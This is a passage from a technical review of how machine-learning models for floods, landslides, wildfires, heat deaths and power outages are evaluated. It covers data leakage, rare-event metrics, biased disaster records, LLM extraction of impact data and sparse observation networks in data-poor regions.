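When the researchers trained on 1950 to 1999 and tested on 2005 to 2013, a calendar-only model predicted whether it would rain the next day with an AUC of 0.849. A random split raised the AUC to 0.867 and the R² for the amount of rain from 0.08 to 0.16. Rain often falls on many stations at once, and a random split puts some of their records for the test day into the training data. To measure how much this information helps, the researchers gave a model the average rainfall at all the other stations on the day being predicted. Its AUC rose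 to 0.921, even with separate training and test years.

The random split also distorted the comparison between models. A random forest given only calendar information scored 0.889 on the random split, higher than any ordinary model scored when tested on later years, including models given the previous week's rainfall.

A chronological split, in which all test data come after the training data, prevents most of this, but a long event can span the dividing date. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), which covers smoke from Californian wildfires, notes that a fire can burn for months under similar weather and with the same smoke source. It therefore holds out whole episodes for testing, each one a single fire as recorded at one monitoring site.

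*DailyWildfireCAN* tests separately how a new year and a new place affect a model's accuracy. One test uses fires from 2024 in regions included in the training data, another uses two groups of fires from 2017 to 2023 in areas left out of training, and the hardest uses fires from 2024 in those left-out areas. A fire agency can compare the scores to see whether a new year or a new place reduces accuracy more.

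Accuracy scores may be most overstated for predictions of harm, because a region has few independent disasters to learn from. In *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026) used boosted trees to predict power cuts in US East Coast counties on 28 dates with widespread outages between 2018 and 2023. The table gives the average error per county and day for models that used only weather variables.

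| Test data | Error in the number of customers without power | Error in the share of customers without power |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of the records | 1,807 | 6.0 percentage points |
| One state left out at a time | 2,186 | 6.1 percentage points |
| One date left out at a time | 2,766 | 7.8 percentage points |

Leaving a state out of the training data worsened predictions of the number of customers without power much more than predictions of the share. The number depends heavily on a county's population, so a model can reduce its error by learning to identify individual counties, which does not help in a new state.

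On dates left out of the training data, no model predicted customer numbers meaningfully better than a simple baseline that gave every county the same average. Customer shares were consistently predictable only for hurricanes. The baseline was hard to beat, though, because its average came from the test data, which no forecaster would have in advance.

The researchers also replaced the weather variables with the output of Prithvi WxC, a general weather model from NASA and IBM. For left-out dates, the error in customer numbers rose to 3,347, even though Prithvi's training data covered the years of the test storms.

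Some models have performed well on new storms. Essus and colleagues list a series of earlier models for parts of Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Hampshire that reached an R² of up to 0.8 on storms left out of training. Those models covered a small region and had data from 373 storms.

### Choosing the places where nothing happened

Researchers also have to choose the non-event places, and they usually use the same rule to choose them for both training and testing, so that rule determines how hard the test is. If every landslide in a study is on a steep slope and every non-event point is on a valley floor, steepness alone separates them and the AUC comes close to 1. The map shows that steep ground is more dangerous than flat ground, but a planner usually needs to know which steep slopes are likely to fail.

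In the Hunza district of Pakistan, Khan and colleagues took their non-landslide points from places with no history of landslides, such as flat or gently sloping land. They take their combined map's AUC of 0.866 as a sign that the model did not overfit, but the test points came from the same hazard maps as the training labels, so the score can't rule out overfitting.

The buffers that many teams draw around recorded events also remove borderline places, which are the hardest to classify, so a wider buffer tends to give a higher score.

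*Improving Landslide Susceptibility Mapping via Non-Landslide Sampling Strategies* compared random non-landslide points with points chosen using thresholds and distance limits. The targeted points raised the AUC from 91.2% to 93.7% and precision from 70.0% to 77.5%. But in a check limited to landslide points, the model with random points scored 88.4%, against 85.3% for the model with targeted points. A higher score can result from an easier test when the sampling rule changes the test as well as the model. A fair comparison would test both models on the same places, drawn at random from the whole area.

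Researchers can also make the task deliberately hard by choosing comparison points that resemble the landslide sites. Rüther and colleagues studied 571 landslides from Storm Hans, which struck southern Norway in August 2023. They drew 571,000 random points within the landslides' range of elevation, slope and relative rainfall, kept the 5,710 most similar to the landslides on those three measures, and picked 571 of these at random. They picked at random because the closest match for each landslide would often have been right beside it.

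This makes a model rely on differences in soil, rock or forest between places that are about equally steep and wet. It suits studying causes, the team's aim, better than mapping a whole region, where the model also has to recognise flat and dry land.

*Hillslope memory of sequential earthquakes* uses a milder version of the same idea. It samples non-landslide pixels only from ground where the shaking passed a threshold, so the model can't score well just by learning where the earthquake was felt.

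### AUC, precision and recall when hazards are rare

To turn a map's scores into yes-or-no answers, a user picks a threshold and flags every place above it. Three measures then describe the result:

- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of affected places that the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of unaffected places that it leaves unflagged.
- Precision is the share of flagged places that are really affected. Some papers, such as *Graph Transformer-Based Flood Susceptibility Mapping* (2025), call it positive predictive value.

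The AUC needs no threshold because it measures only how well the model ranks affected places above unaffected ones. If the places within each class stay the same, the AUC, recall and specificity don't depend on how common the hazard is, but precision does. The following table compares the results of a model with 90% recall and 90% specificity on a balanced test set and on a landscape where one place in a hundred is affected.

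| | Balanced test set | Landscape with 1% affected |
|---|---|---|
| Affected places | 1,000 | 100 |
| Unaffected places | 1,000 | 9,900 |
| Affected places flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Unaffected places flagged | 100 | 990 |
| Precision | 900 / 1,000 = 90% | 90 / 1,080 = 8.3% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but in the landscape eleven of every twelve flagged places are false alarms. If p is the share of places affected, the general formula is:

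precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

With p = 0.01 and recall still at 90%, the specificity would have to be about 99.1% for even half of the flags to be correct.

Such a map is still good enough for deciding where to send surveyors, because the flagged places make up about 11% of the land and contain 90% of the affected places, but it is a poor basis for ordering evacuations. On a susceptibility map, some apparent false alarms may be slopes that will fail in a later storm.

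Overall accuracy, the share of all places classified correctly, is even less informative for rare hazards. If a hazard affects 1% of places, a map that marks every place as safe is 99% accurate.

Reporting more measures doesn't help if they are all calculated from the same balanced points. Pourghasemi and colleagues write that several other measures, including the Gini coefficient, confirmed their AUC values. But by their own formula the Gini coefficient is twice the AUC minus one, so it gives no independent confirmation of the AUC.

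The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) is more sensitive than the AUC to false alarms when events are rare, because it summarises precision over all levels of recall. *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale* (Mundayatt, Anil and colleagues, 2026) reports both for held-out places in Nepal and the Indian state of Kerala. For floods in Nepal, models trained separately for each ecological zone had an AUC of 0.728 and a PR-AUC of 0.512. Models that could also use data from neighbouring zones reached 0.886 and 0.823.

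A random ranking has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of affected places in the test set, so a score of 0.512 would be barely better than random if half the places were affected, but far better if only 1% were. PR-AUC therefore reflects performance in a real landscape only if the test set has the same share of affected places as that landscape.

### Other ways the answers leak

A test score tends to be too high if researchers also used it to choose their predictors or settings. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally good and chance alone moves each one's AUC by about 0.02. If these errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would be nearly 0.04 too high on average. Versions tested on the same points tend to make similar errors, so the overstatement is usually smaller.

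Even a choice as minor as the size of the test set can inflate a score. Khan and colleagues tried several training/test splits, including 80/20 and 60/40, and kept 70/30 because it gave the best result.

Nested cross-validation, which Rüther and colleagues used, prevents the test data from influencing these choices. An outer loop holds out one fold, and an inner loop divides the remaining data again to choose the settings. The chosen model then predicts the held-out fold, and the procedure repeats for every outer fold. If neighbouring places are similar, both loops need spatial blocks, or the inner loop will favour settings that help the model memorise.

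Sweet and colleagues tested how different ways of splitting the data during tuning affected predictions for new years and regions. Models tuned with random folds reached a median R² of 0.37, compared with 0.42 for models tuned on blocks of years or on groups with similar climates. But blocking did not always help. Tuning on clusters of nearby places gave much worse results, possibly in part because the team had capped the number of predictors at 20.

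Some predictors reveal the outcome because they were recorded after the event. *A Nationwide Benchmark for Wildfire Initial Attack Failure Prediction* (2026) tests models that predict whether the first firefighters to arrive will fail to contain a fire. Its software removes the final size of the fire, the time of containment and any satellite detections made after the day of discovery. A model that used these would score very well but would be useless when a fire starts, because none of them would be known yet.

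Satellite images can cause the same kind of leakage in hazard maps. A landslide strips a slope of its plants, so an image taken afterwards may show the scar. A model that uses plant cover as a predictor can then learn to detect old landslides instead of predicting new ones. The Iranian map by Yousefi and colleagues could have this problem because it uses vegetation images from 2018.

Data preparation can also leak information from the test set into the training set. This happens when researchers rescale predictors or fill gaps using averages from all the data. The wildfire benchmark avoids this by calculating such values from the training data alone.

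Some landslide studies also sample several points inside each scar. If they then split the points at random into training and test sets, points from the same landslide end up in both. Rüther and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Dou and colleagues in which sampling several points per scar scored highest, and this leakage could be part of the reason.

### Can spatial blocks be too strict?

*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) describes a dispute over how to evaluate map accuracy, which began with ecological maps whose scores changed greatly with the test. In a study of forest biomass in central Africa by Ploton and colleagues, for example, R² ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the evaluation method. Wadoux and colleagues argued against spatial cross-validation in a 2021 paper titled *Spatial cross-validation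 is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*.

Wadoux and colleagues define a map's accuracy as its average error over all the places it covers. The best way to estimate this is to check the map at new places chosen at random, with known probabilities, from the whole mapped area. The estimate is then unbiased even if neighbouring places are alike. Spatial cross-validation instead tests the model on held-out blocks, where it must predict far from any training point. If the training points are spread evenly over the region, most places on the map are close to one, so predicting the held-out blocks is harder than predicting most of the map. Wadoux and colleagues therefore reject spatial cross-validation altogether, but accept random cross-validation as a possible substitute when no random sample is available.

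Their evidence came from a simulation of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, where they could calculate the true error because they knew the biomass at every location. Spatial cross-validation severely overstated the error when the training points were scattered at random. But random cross-validation considerably understated it when the points were clustered, which also supports the case against random tests. Hazard inventories are often clustered, because landslides occur in groups and people record more of them near roads.

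The ideal check is to pick places at random and inspect images of them after a storm, but this is difficult when the hazard is rare. If landslides affect 1% of places, a team would need to inspect about 10,000 places to find 100 that were affected.

Linnenbrink and colleagues favour a reply that Milà and colleagues made in 2022: the test should be as hard as the map's actual task. One method, k-nearest neighbour distance matching, does this in three steps:

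1. Measure the distance from each place on the map to the nearest training point.
2. For a possible division into folds, measure the distance from each held-out point to the nearest point left in training.
3. Choose the division for which the two sets of distances are most alike.

The matching method produces nearly random folds when the data are evenly scattered and folds that are farther apart when the data are clustered. Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the Amazon simulation 100 times for each of four sampling patterns, and the matched folds estimated the true error reliably in three of the four. When the model had to predict a new region, all the cross-validation methods, including spatial blocks, underestimated the error. These tests are not independent, because Linnenbrink also led the work that introduced the matching method, but the team has published its code.

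These results suggest that the same model can need different tests for different uses. If a map fills in unsurveyed slopes between surveyed ones, it should be tested on held-out points about as far from the training data as those slopes are. If the model will be used in a neighbouring district without records, the test should leave out whole districts, and if it will forecast the next season, the test should leave out years. Even leaving out years is not enough to test projections for a warmer climate.

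### Where a score applies

A single accuracy score for a whole map can hide large areas where the model's predictions are unreliable. In 2021, Meyer and Pebesma proposed a way to mark these areas, which they call the area of applicability. Linnenbrink and colleagues, whose team includes Meyer, explain that the method relies on similarity between predictors instead of distance on the ground.

For every place on the map, the method measures how much the combination of slope, rainfall, soil and other predictors differs from those in the training data. It sets a limit based on the same differences for the held-out points in cross-validation. Places beyond the limit are outside the area of applicability, and the cross-validation score doesn't apply to them. A high mountain valley only a few kilometres from the training points may fall outside if those points all came from the foothills.

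A cross-validation score applies only to places about as similar to the training data as the held-out points were. Random folds make held-out points very similar to training points, so the score applies to a small area. Spatial folds usually give a lower score that holds over a larger area. A paper that publishes a random cross-validation score for an entire map therefore extends the higher score beyond the area where it holds.

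In the Amazon simulation, the cross-validation scores came closer to the true error once Linnenbrink and colleagues left out places beyond the limit. However, the method can compare places only by their recorded predictors. If two valleys match on all of these but one has an unmapped layer of weak clay, the method will count both as similar to the training data.

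## What records of past disasters do the models learn from, and what is missing from them?

A better split between training and test data can't correct for missing records, because even a strict spatial test compares a model's predictions with the same kind of records it was trained on. If a flood hit two towns but officials recorded it in only one, the model learns to treat the other as safe, and the test counts that prediction as correct.

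### Where the labels come from

Most labels come from the six sources below. One is the Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT), a public list of disasters worldwide that the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium started in 1988.

| Source | Usual detail | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Event inventory | A point or outline for each landslide, flood or fire, often with only a rough date | Events in places nobody surveyed, and usually the harm they did |
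| National loss database | A date and a district or municipality, with deaths and damaged houses | Whatever local officials did not report, often including costs |
| EM-DAT | One entry per disaster and country | Small disasters, and much of the economic loss |
| Insurance claims | The insured property, the date and the payment | Uninsured property and most harm to people |
| Death register | Daily deaths in a city or region | Whether heat contributed to a particular death |
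| Emergency reports | Dates and affected municipalities | Minor damage, and often the cost and exact location |

Whether an event appears in an inventory often depends partly on the harm it caused. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Harnessing emerging technologies to address data gaps in natural disaster risk management* that landslides typically enter the record only when they do substantial damage to infrastructure or communities. A susceptibility map based on such an inventory can show an empty valley as safer than a settled one with identical slopes.

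Insurers hold some of the most detailed loss data but rarely publish it. The public figures are mostly totals, such as deaths per event or crop losses per year (de Brito, Madureira and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data*). *Uncounted costs*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, reports that estimates of disaster losses also tend to favour insured losses, because insurers have comprehensive data about what they insure.

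### What EM-DAT leaves out

A disaster enters EM-DAT if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or an appeal for international help. PreventionWeb's *Disaster losses and statistics* reports that smaller events can together cause as much damage as large ones, but official statistics often ignore them. For 1971 to 2002, EM-DAT lists 97 disasters in Colombia, while DesInventar, a system that many countries use for their national loss databases, lists more than 19,000, according to In Development's *Disaster Data’s Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*. Part of that gap arises because the two databases define a single event differently, so the counts don't show what share of the harm EM-DAT missed.

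The entries are also incomplete. Jones, Guha-Sapir and Tubeuf (2022), in *Human and economic impacts of natural disasters*, examined EM-DAT's natural disasters from 1990 to 2020. Total deaths were missing for only 1.3% of events, but total damages were missing for 41.5%, insured damages for 88.1% and reconstruction costs for 96.2%. In Development gives a higher figure for missing economic losses, 80% of events from 2000 to 2020. Jones and colleagues found that gaps became more likely after 2002, so the later period could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

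The types of data missing from disaster records vary with a country's income. Damage figures were more likely to be missing for lower-income countries, and In Development reports that only 4% of African disasters in EM-DAT have one. But the number of people affected was missing for about 36% of events in high-income countries and only 18% in low-income ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that international aid, which depends largely on death tolls and injury counts, encourages poorer countries to report human losses more fully.

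Deadlier disasters were also more likely to lack a damage figure, so an analyst who deletes incomplete entries loses a disproportionate number of deadly disasters in poor countries. Filling the gaps with zeros is no better, because a model would then learn that these disasters cost nothing. Jones and colleagues found that, of the 20 most cited studies that use EM-DAT, one filled gaps with zeros and eight didn't mention missing data.

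It is unclear what analysts should do instead. EM-DAT (2024) recommends advanced methods, and Jones and colleagues suggest multiple imputation. This method fills each gap several times with plausible values, and the spread of those values reflects the uncertainty. The usual form of this method assumes that the recorded information explains why other values are missing, which nobody can test directly. *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk* uses only reported values, on the grounds that no validated method exists for filling such gaps without bias.

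Many heatwaves may be missing from EM-DAT. Jones and colleagues found that extreme temperatures and droughts were more likely than other disasters to lack damage figures, but their analysis covers only recorded events, so it can't count the missing heatwaves. Doctors often record a death during a heatwave as heart or lung disease, so the heat shows up only as excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected for the time of year. Someone has to calculate that excess before the event can pass the database's ten-death threshold.

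UNDRR's *Closing climate and disaster data gaps* found substantial differences between global databases, even in the number of deaths they record. Comparing EM-DAT with another database doesn't show which is right.

### How a model learns reporting effort

The number of events in a record depends on two things:

recorded events = actual events × share that someone records

Suppose two districts each have ten damaging floods in a decade. One has a well-staffed emergency office that records nine of them, and the other records three. A model trained on these records will estimate that the first district is three times as dangerous.

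A model can make this mistake even without the name of the district. Many studies predict the hazard from income, population density and distance from a road, all of which help to predict whether someone will record an event. A road can also make landslides more likely by cutting into a slope, so its apparent effect may be partly real. Researchers can't separate the two explanations using the records alone. They would need at least one evenly surveyed area, such as a valley where a team mapped every landslide after a storm, including those far from roads.

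Changes in reporting over time cause a similar error. EM-DAT lists far more disasters for recent decades than for earlier ones, but Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* attributes at least some of the increase to better reporting. Temperatures rose over the same decades, so in a model trained on the raw counts, the effect of better reporting could appear as an effect of warming.

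### Why impact data favour simple models

A model that predicts harm from disasters often has only a few hundred or a few thousand examples to learn from. A large neural network easily overfits a dataset this small, and it can also fit errors in the labels, such as a wrong date or an unreported flood. Simpler models are less able to do either.

*Machine and deep learning for modelling heat-health relationships* (Boudreault, Campagna and Chebana, 2023) reports the Montreal comparison of nine models. The models predicted daily deaths, although Ferrario and colleagues describe the outcome as weekly deaths. Boudreault and colleagues used weekly values only to compare the models during heatwaves.

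The data covered May to September of each year from 1998 to 2019, or 3,366 days. Boudreault and colleagues first subtracted the long-term trend and the effects of season, weekdays and holidays. The models then predicted how far each day's deaths were above or below the expected number, using temperature, humidity, wind and five air pollutants on that day and over the previous week. The team trained the models on the years up to 2013 and tested them on the rest.

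| Model | Daily deaths, 2014 to 2019 | Peak in the 2018 heatwave |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees and random forest | Best, with an R² of 3% to 4% | Missed |
| Single decision tree, generalised additive model and distributed lag model | Next best | Reproduced |
| Three neural networks, including an LSTM | R² close to zero | Missed |
| Linear regression | Worst | Missed |

A generalised additive model fits a smooth curve for each predictor and adds the curves. A distributed lag model also spreads the effect of a hot day over the days that follow. Both models can show deaths rising steeply at high temperatures. A random forest averages thousands of decision trees, which tends to flatten rare peaks.

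Most of the daily variation in deaths is chance, so an R² of 4% does not mean the model failed. Montreal averaged about 68 deaths a day. If deaths occurred independently at that rate, the daily count would have a standard deviation of √68, or about 8.2. The random forest's typical error in cross-validation was 8.7 to 8.8 deaths, so even a perfect model of heat and pollution could have reduced it only slightly. The overall score and the heatwave result differ because the score mostly reflects ordinary days, while a health agency cares most about the few days with many extra deaths.

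The models' ranking changed when the researchers used 39 years of data, which meant leaving out fine-particle pollution. The best R² rose to 6.5%, although the test years were different. One of the neural networks came close to the random forest, and linear regression did better than the additive model. The random forest and boosted trees now reproduced the peaks of both the 2010 and 2018 heatwaves, but the LSTM still did badly.

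Much of the apparent weakness of complex models in Montreal therefore came from the short record. The heatwave results are also weak evidence, because the team judged them by eye on one or two events. In other studies that Boudreault and colleagues cite, an LSTM beat a random forest at predicting heat-related illness, and an additive model predicted heatstroke best. All these comparisons use models from before 2025.

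### Daily damage on the Veneto coast

Records of physical damage are usually even sparser than death registers. In *A machine learning approach to evaluate coastal risks*, Dal Barco, Maraschini and colleagues (2024) predicted whether storms, heavy rain or high seas would cause harm on a given day in each of eleven coastal municipalities in Veneto.

The researchers took their labels from regional decrees that declare a state of crisis. Each decree lists dates and municipalities, but does not specify which municipality was harmed on which date, or link the type of damage to either. The researchers checked every event against local newspapers and added events that the decrees had missed. This gave 447 cases from 2009 to 2019 in which a municipality was harmed on a particular day, or about 1% of all combinations of municipality and day.

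Because there were so few cases, the team cut a long list of weather and sea indicators to the few that improved predictions, and kept the models small. A neural network with two hidden layers of five units and a support vector machine both did slightly better than a random forest. In the test years, from 2017 on, the network flagged 153 of the 161 municipality-days with recorded harm (95% recall). But about seven out of eight of the roughly 1,200 municipality-days it flagged had no recorded harm (13% precision).

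The paper's headline score for this network is a weighted F1 of 0.94. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the weighted version gives days with and without harm equal total weight, as if harm occurred on half of all days. The unweighted F1 was 0.23. The unweighted figures are more relevant to a town that would act on each warning. The team also used the test data to choose the warning threshold, though the score hardly changed for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6.

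Some of the false alarms may have been correct predictions, because the decrees and newspapers did not record all damage. The labels also don't record how many places in a municipality were damaged, so one flooded street in Venice counts the same as a hundred. The researchers therefore couldn't adjust for a municipality's size or population, and larger and more populous municipalities appeared more affected. In the thinly populated Po Delta, probably only the most serious events reached the records. The model used the municipality as a predictor, so it could learn these differences in the records as if they were differences in danger.

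Dal Barco, Maraschini and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI and climate change scenarios for multi-risk assessment*, estimated yearly risk with a two-stage model and reported an error of about 20% on present-day data. That error is relative to recorded harm, so it doesn't account for harm that nobody recorded.

### Labels from satellite images

Satellites can reduce reporting bias because they photograph remote valleys as well as cities. Night-time lights can also show how quickly an area recovers.

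Ferrario and colleagues warn that changes in light or season between images taken before and after a disaster can look like damage. Their review lists many studies of damage detection but gives no error rates for them, so readers can't tell from it how often damage labels from such images are wrong. The error rate matters most when damage is rare, because false detections can then easily outnumber true ones.

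Satellite images also do not show much of the harm, including deaths, lost wages and water damage inside buildings with intact roofs. Labels made from these images are therefore better suited to event inventories than to records of loss.

### Labels from newspapers, social media and reports

Text can supply some of what images miss. For example, Sodoge and colleagues (2023) trained models to sort newspaper reports of drought into 25 types of impact on sectors such as forestry, livestock and transport. Language models have since made much larger collections possible. Mayo and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini to extract about 2.6 million flood records from news for the Groundsource dataset, and Li and colleagues (2025) built Wikimpacts, a global database of climate impacts, from Wikipedia.

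Andreozzi, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) give detailed error rates for this approach in *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records*. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to search 10,000 documents from PreventionWeb, UNDRR's online library, for disasters that had actually happened. The model had to choose the hazard from a fixed list and give the date, the affected places and supporting evidence. It produced 3,572 records from 1,913 documents.

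To test the method, the researchers annotated 217 document excerpts by hand. GPT-5 had the following results on the 171 excerpts that described at least one event.

| What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Type of hazard | F1 of 92% |
| Year | F1 of 91% |
| Place names, exact match | F1 of 66% |
| Place names, allowing small differences in wording | F1 of 80% |
| All three fields together | F1 of 86% |
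| Documents with every field right | 44% |

GPT-5's 86% is nearly double the 44% scored by an older method that recognises names and looks them up in a list. The newer GPT-5.4 scored 86.6%, which is too small an improvement to mean much. GPT-5 reported an event in 11 of the 46 excerpts that the researchers treated as describing none.

The scores also don't measure whether a model matched each hazard to the right place and year, because Andreozzi and colleagues pooled all the hazards, places and years in a document before scoring them. If a report describes a 2010 flood in one city and a 2015 flood in another, a model that swaps the years still gets a perfect score. If that output were used to train a hazard model, the training data would contain two false labels and lack the two true ones.

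Software that turns place names into map locations introduces further errors. In the full run, it found a match for 81% of the place names. The researchers checked 75 of these matches, and 58 (77%) had the right place and extent. Almost all the others had the right place but the wrong extent. Together, these rates imply that only about 63% of the extracted place names (0.81 × 0.77) were mapped to the correct area. Even a correct area may be a whole district when the flood covered only a few streets.

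The system read only the first 12,000 characters of each document, less than half the median length, so a document without a record may still describe a disaster. Several records can also describe the same event.

The texts that models learn from are biased, and better language models won't remove that bias. De Brito and colleagues reviewed 64 studies that extracted impacts from text. Of these, 45 used social media, where young and urban people are over-represented. They cite a finding that a disaster in Africa needs 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe to receive coverage in Western media. The volume of digital text has also grown, which can make impacts appear to increase when they haven't. Dividing the number of reports by the total number of articles published in the same period corrects for this growth, but not for changes in what editors consider newsworthy.

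Text has so far filled little of the gap in heatwave records. Of the 64 studies, 35 covered storms and 30 covered floods, but fewer than three covered heatwaves. In the PreventionWeb collection, 77 of the 3,572 records (about 2%) are about heat.

Only four of the studies tried to extract quantities such as death tolls or financial losses. Reports often give vague figures such as "hundreds of deaths", and their totals change for weeks after an event. De Brito and colleagues point out that software then has to classify each new number as an update, a duplicate or additional harm.

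### Why people still have to compile records

Researchers can measure these errors only by comparing the extracted records with reliable ones. Ferrario and colleagues therefore regard sensor measurements and catalogues compiled by people as essential for validation, even as images and text add new data. Language models also need to be checked against reliable records, and *WXImpactBench* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests them on regional newspaper accounts of disruptive weather.

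Agreement between two databases is weaker evidence that they are accurate if they share sources. EM-DAT draws partly on the press, so a news-based dataset may match it because both relied on the same article. De Brito and colleagues recommend using EM-DAT to calibrate new datasets but not as the ground truth. A household survey or a building-by-building inspection provides a more independent check but takes a lot of labor and time. Huang and colleagues report that China's first national disaster census needed about five million people and more than two years.

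### What a usable catalogue would contain

Ferrario and colleagues call for open disaster catalogues, and other researchers have described what the entries should contain. Each entry should give the date of the harm, precisely enough to match it with the weather. In Veneto, this meant recording the day. The footprint should show where the harm occurred, which often differs from the flooded area. For instance, a flooded substation can cut off power to streets that stayed dry.

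A catalogue for multi-hazard work also has to record the order of events. The system built by Andreozzi and colleagues can combine hazards in one label, such as earthquake and tsunami, but it lists them by how prominent they are in the document. A model trained on such labels could learn that two hazards occur together but not which one triggered the other.

The type of harm matters too. Dal Barco and colleagues wanted to know which buildings or activities each event had damaged, and how severely, to include local exposure and vulnerability in their model. Jones and colleagues suggest recording losses first in physical units, such as the number of damaged buildings or days without electricity. Economists can convert these into money later, which would avoid many of the blanks left when nobody can estimate a cost soon after the event.

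De Brito and colleagues also want each entry to include its source, its uncertainty and any later revisions, and each dataset to come with a description of its coverage and likely biases. Knowing the coverage would help a modeller distinguish a district that had no floods from one where nobody recorded them.

Open access is harder when the evidence comes from insurers or newspapers. Copyright may prevent a project from publishing the articles it used, but the project can usually publish the facts it extracted, with the source and retrieval date of each article, so that others can look up the original and correct mistakes.

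## How do gaps in weather and satellite observations affect predictions in data-poor regions?

Many models use damage records as labels and instrument measurements, such as rainfall and soil moisture, as predictors. These instruments are also scarce in many of the places most at risk. Some river basins have poor rainfall data and no flow measurements for training a model or testing its forecasts.

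### How measurement errors reach the prediction

| Source | What it provides | Main weakness | Effect on a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather stations | Rainfall and temperature at one point | A storm can pass between two distant stations | The input shows a dry day before a flood |
| Ground radar | Rain over a wide area, every few minutes | Rare in poorer countries | Forecasts for the next few hours lack the storm's position |
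| River gauges | Water level and flow | Few rivers have one | The model can't learn how that river responds, and nobody can check its forecasts |
| Satellites | Images, rainfall estimates, surface soil moisture | Cloud, long gaps between passes, no view of deeper soil | A short flood may leave no trace in the data |
| Reanalysis | A complete grid of past weather | Few stations to correct it in data-poor regions | Rain appears in the wrong place or amount |

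A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model. Its weaknesses are easy to miss because it has a value for every place and hour. Where stations are plentiful, their measurements keep it close to the actual weather, but elsewhere it relies more on the physical model.

Suppose a model is trained on rivers in a region where the reanalysis gives the right rainfall, and 100 mm in a day causes a flood. In another region, the reanalysis gives 80 mm whenever 100 mm falls, so the model will underestimate floods there. If that region had river gauges, the model could learn during training that a reported 80 mm means a flood there, but without them it cannot correct the error.

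*AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) compared wet-day rainfall in 2,003 river basins using two datasets from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), its ERA5-Land reanalysis and its one-day-ahead forecasts. The typical difference was 4.5% of average wet-day rainfall, but it exceeded 11.9% in a tenth of the basins and reached 63.8% in the worst. The datasets agreed best in North America and Europe, and the largest differences were in Africa and South America. The comparison doesn't show which dataset is wrong where they differ, and close agreement doesn't prove accuracy because the same centre produced both.

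The same team ran one river model with progressively worse rainfall forecasts. They scored it with a version of the Kling-Gupta efficiency, which combines timing, variability and total volume, and equals 1 for a perfect prediction. The median score fell from 0.66 with one-day-ahead forecasts to 0.22 with ten-day-ahead ones. Almost all of the loss came from timing, because the model still predicted about the right amount of water overall but on the wrong days.

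### Where the instruments and the researchers are

Africa has 37 weather radars, while Europe and the United States together have 636, according to Tiggeloven and colleagues. They add that more than half of the African stations are too inaccurate for reliable forecasting. The radar counts are at least three years old and come from a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) database, cited in a commentary by Tzachor, Richards and Gudoshava. Africa covers about 30 million square kilometres and the other two about 20 million, although Tiggeloven and colleagues describe the two areas as similar in size. Europe and the United States therefore have about 26 times as many radars per square kilometre.

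Radar is most useful for tracking storms over the next few hours. The global river models from Google and ECMWF described below don't use it as a direct input, so missing rain and river gauges affect them more than missing radar does. According to Eos' *Building Better Weather Networks*, Africa has on average one-eighth the weather station density the WMO recommends, and Germany has more reporting surface stations than all of Africa. WMO members set up the Global Basic Observing Network in 2019 to improve coverage.

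River gauges are also unevenly distributed. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts*, report that only a few percent of the world's watersheds have one. Across 117 countries, they found a correlation of 0.61 between the logarithm of national income and the logarithm of the total length of public river records. Part of that correlation may reflect country size, since larger countries tend to have both larger economies and more rivers.

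River measurements are also becoming less available worldwide, according to *Global hydrological reanalyses* (2024). Taccari and colleagues had 18,588 usable gauges for training, but only 2,003 had continuous records for their test period, 2021 to 2024. Many of the national collections they used contain nothing after 2018 or 2019, so part of the drop comes from late publication rather than closed gauges. The gauges with continuous records were also disproportionately on large rivers.

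Research is concentrated in much the same places. Of the 153 papers that Ferrario and colleagues reviewed, 35.5% had a lead author in Europe, 27.0% in East Asia and 21.1% in North America. Less than 5% had one in Africa, South America or Oceania. Africa's share of study locations was slightly higher, at 5.0%, and South and South-East Asia's was 10.6%. Since the reviewers selected papers partly for geographical variety, the literature as a whole may be even more uneven. Tiggeloven and colleagues mapped 158 study locations and found a similar pattern, with dense clusters in China, India, Japan and South-East Asia and few sites in Africa or South America.

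Ferrario and colleagues conclude that researchers often develop methods in high-income regions and apply them elsewhere. These methods can leave out conditions that matter locally. For example, the Limpopo basin in southern Africa has at least 345 dams, but the large river datasets researchers use to develop models commonly omit dams.

### Learning from measured rivers to predict unmeasured ones

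Researchers predict the flow of a river without a gauge by training one model on thousands of rivers that have gauges. For each river, they give the model the weather and a description of the catchment (the area that drains to the gauge), including its slope, soil, land cover and climate. The model can learn, for example, that rivers in steep catchments with thin soil rise quickly after rain. Researchers get the same description of an unmeasured river's catchment from global maps, and the model predicts the river's flow from what it learned about similar rivers, a process called transfer.

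Nearing and colleagues used 5,680 gauges to test how well an LSTM, which became the first version of Google's global flood model, transfers to new locations. They split the gauges into ten random groups for cross-validation and separated the training and test periods by at least a year, because the model uses the previous 365 days of weather. Every test prediction was therefore for a gauge and a period outside the training data.

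The Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS) is a physical model that ECMWF runs for the European Union. For floods of a size that a river reaches once every two years on average, the LSTM had a higher F1 score than GloFAS at 70% of the gauges. The comparison favored GloFAS in one respect, because its developers had tuned it on some of the test rivers.

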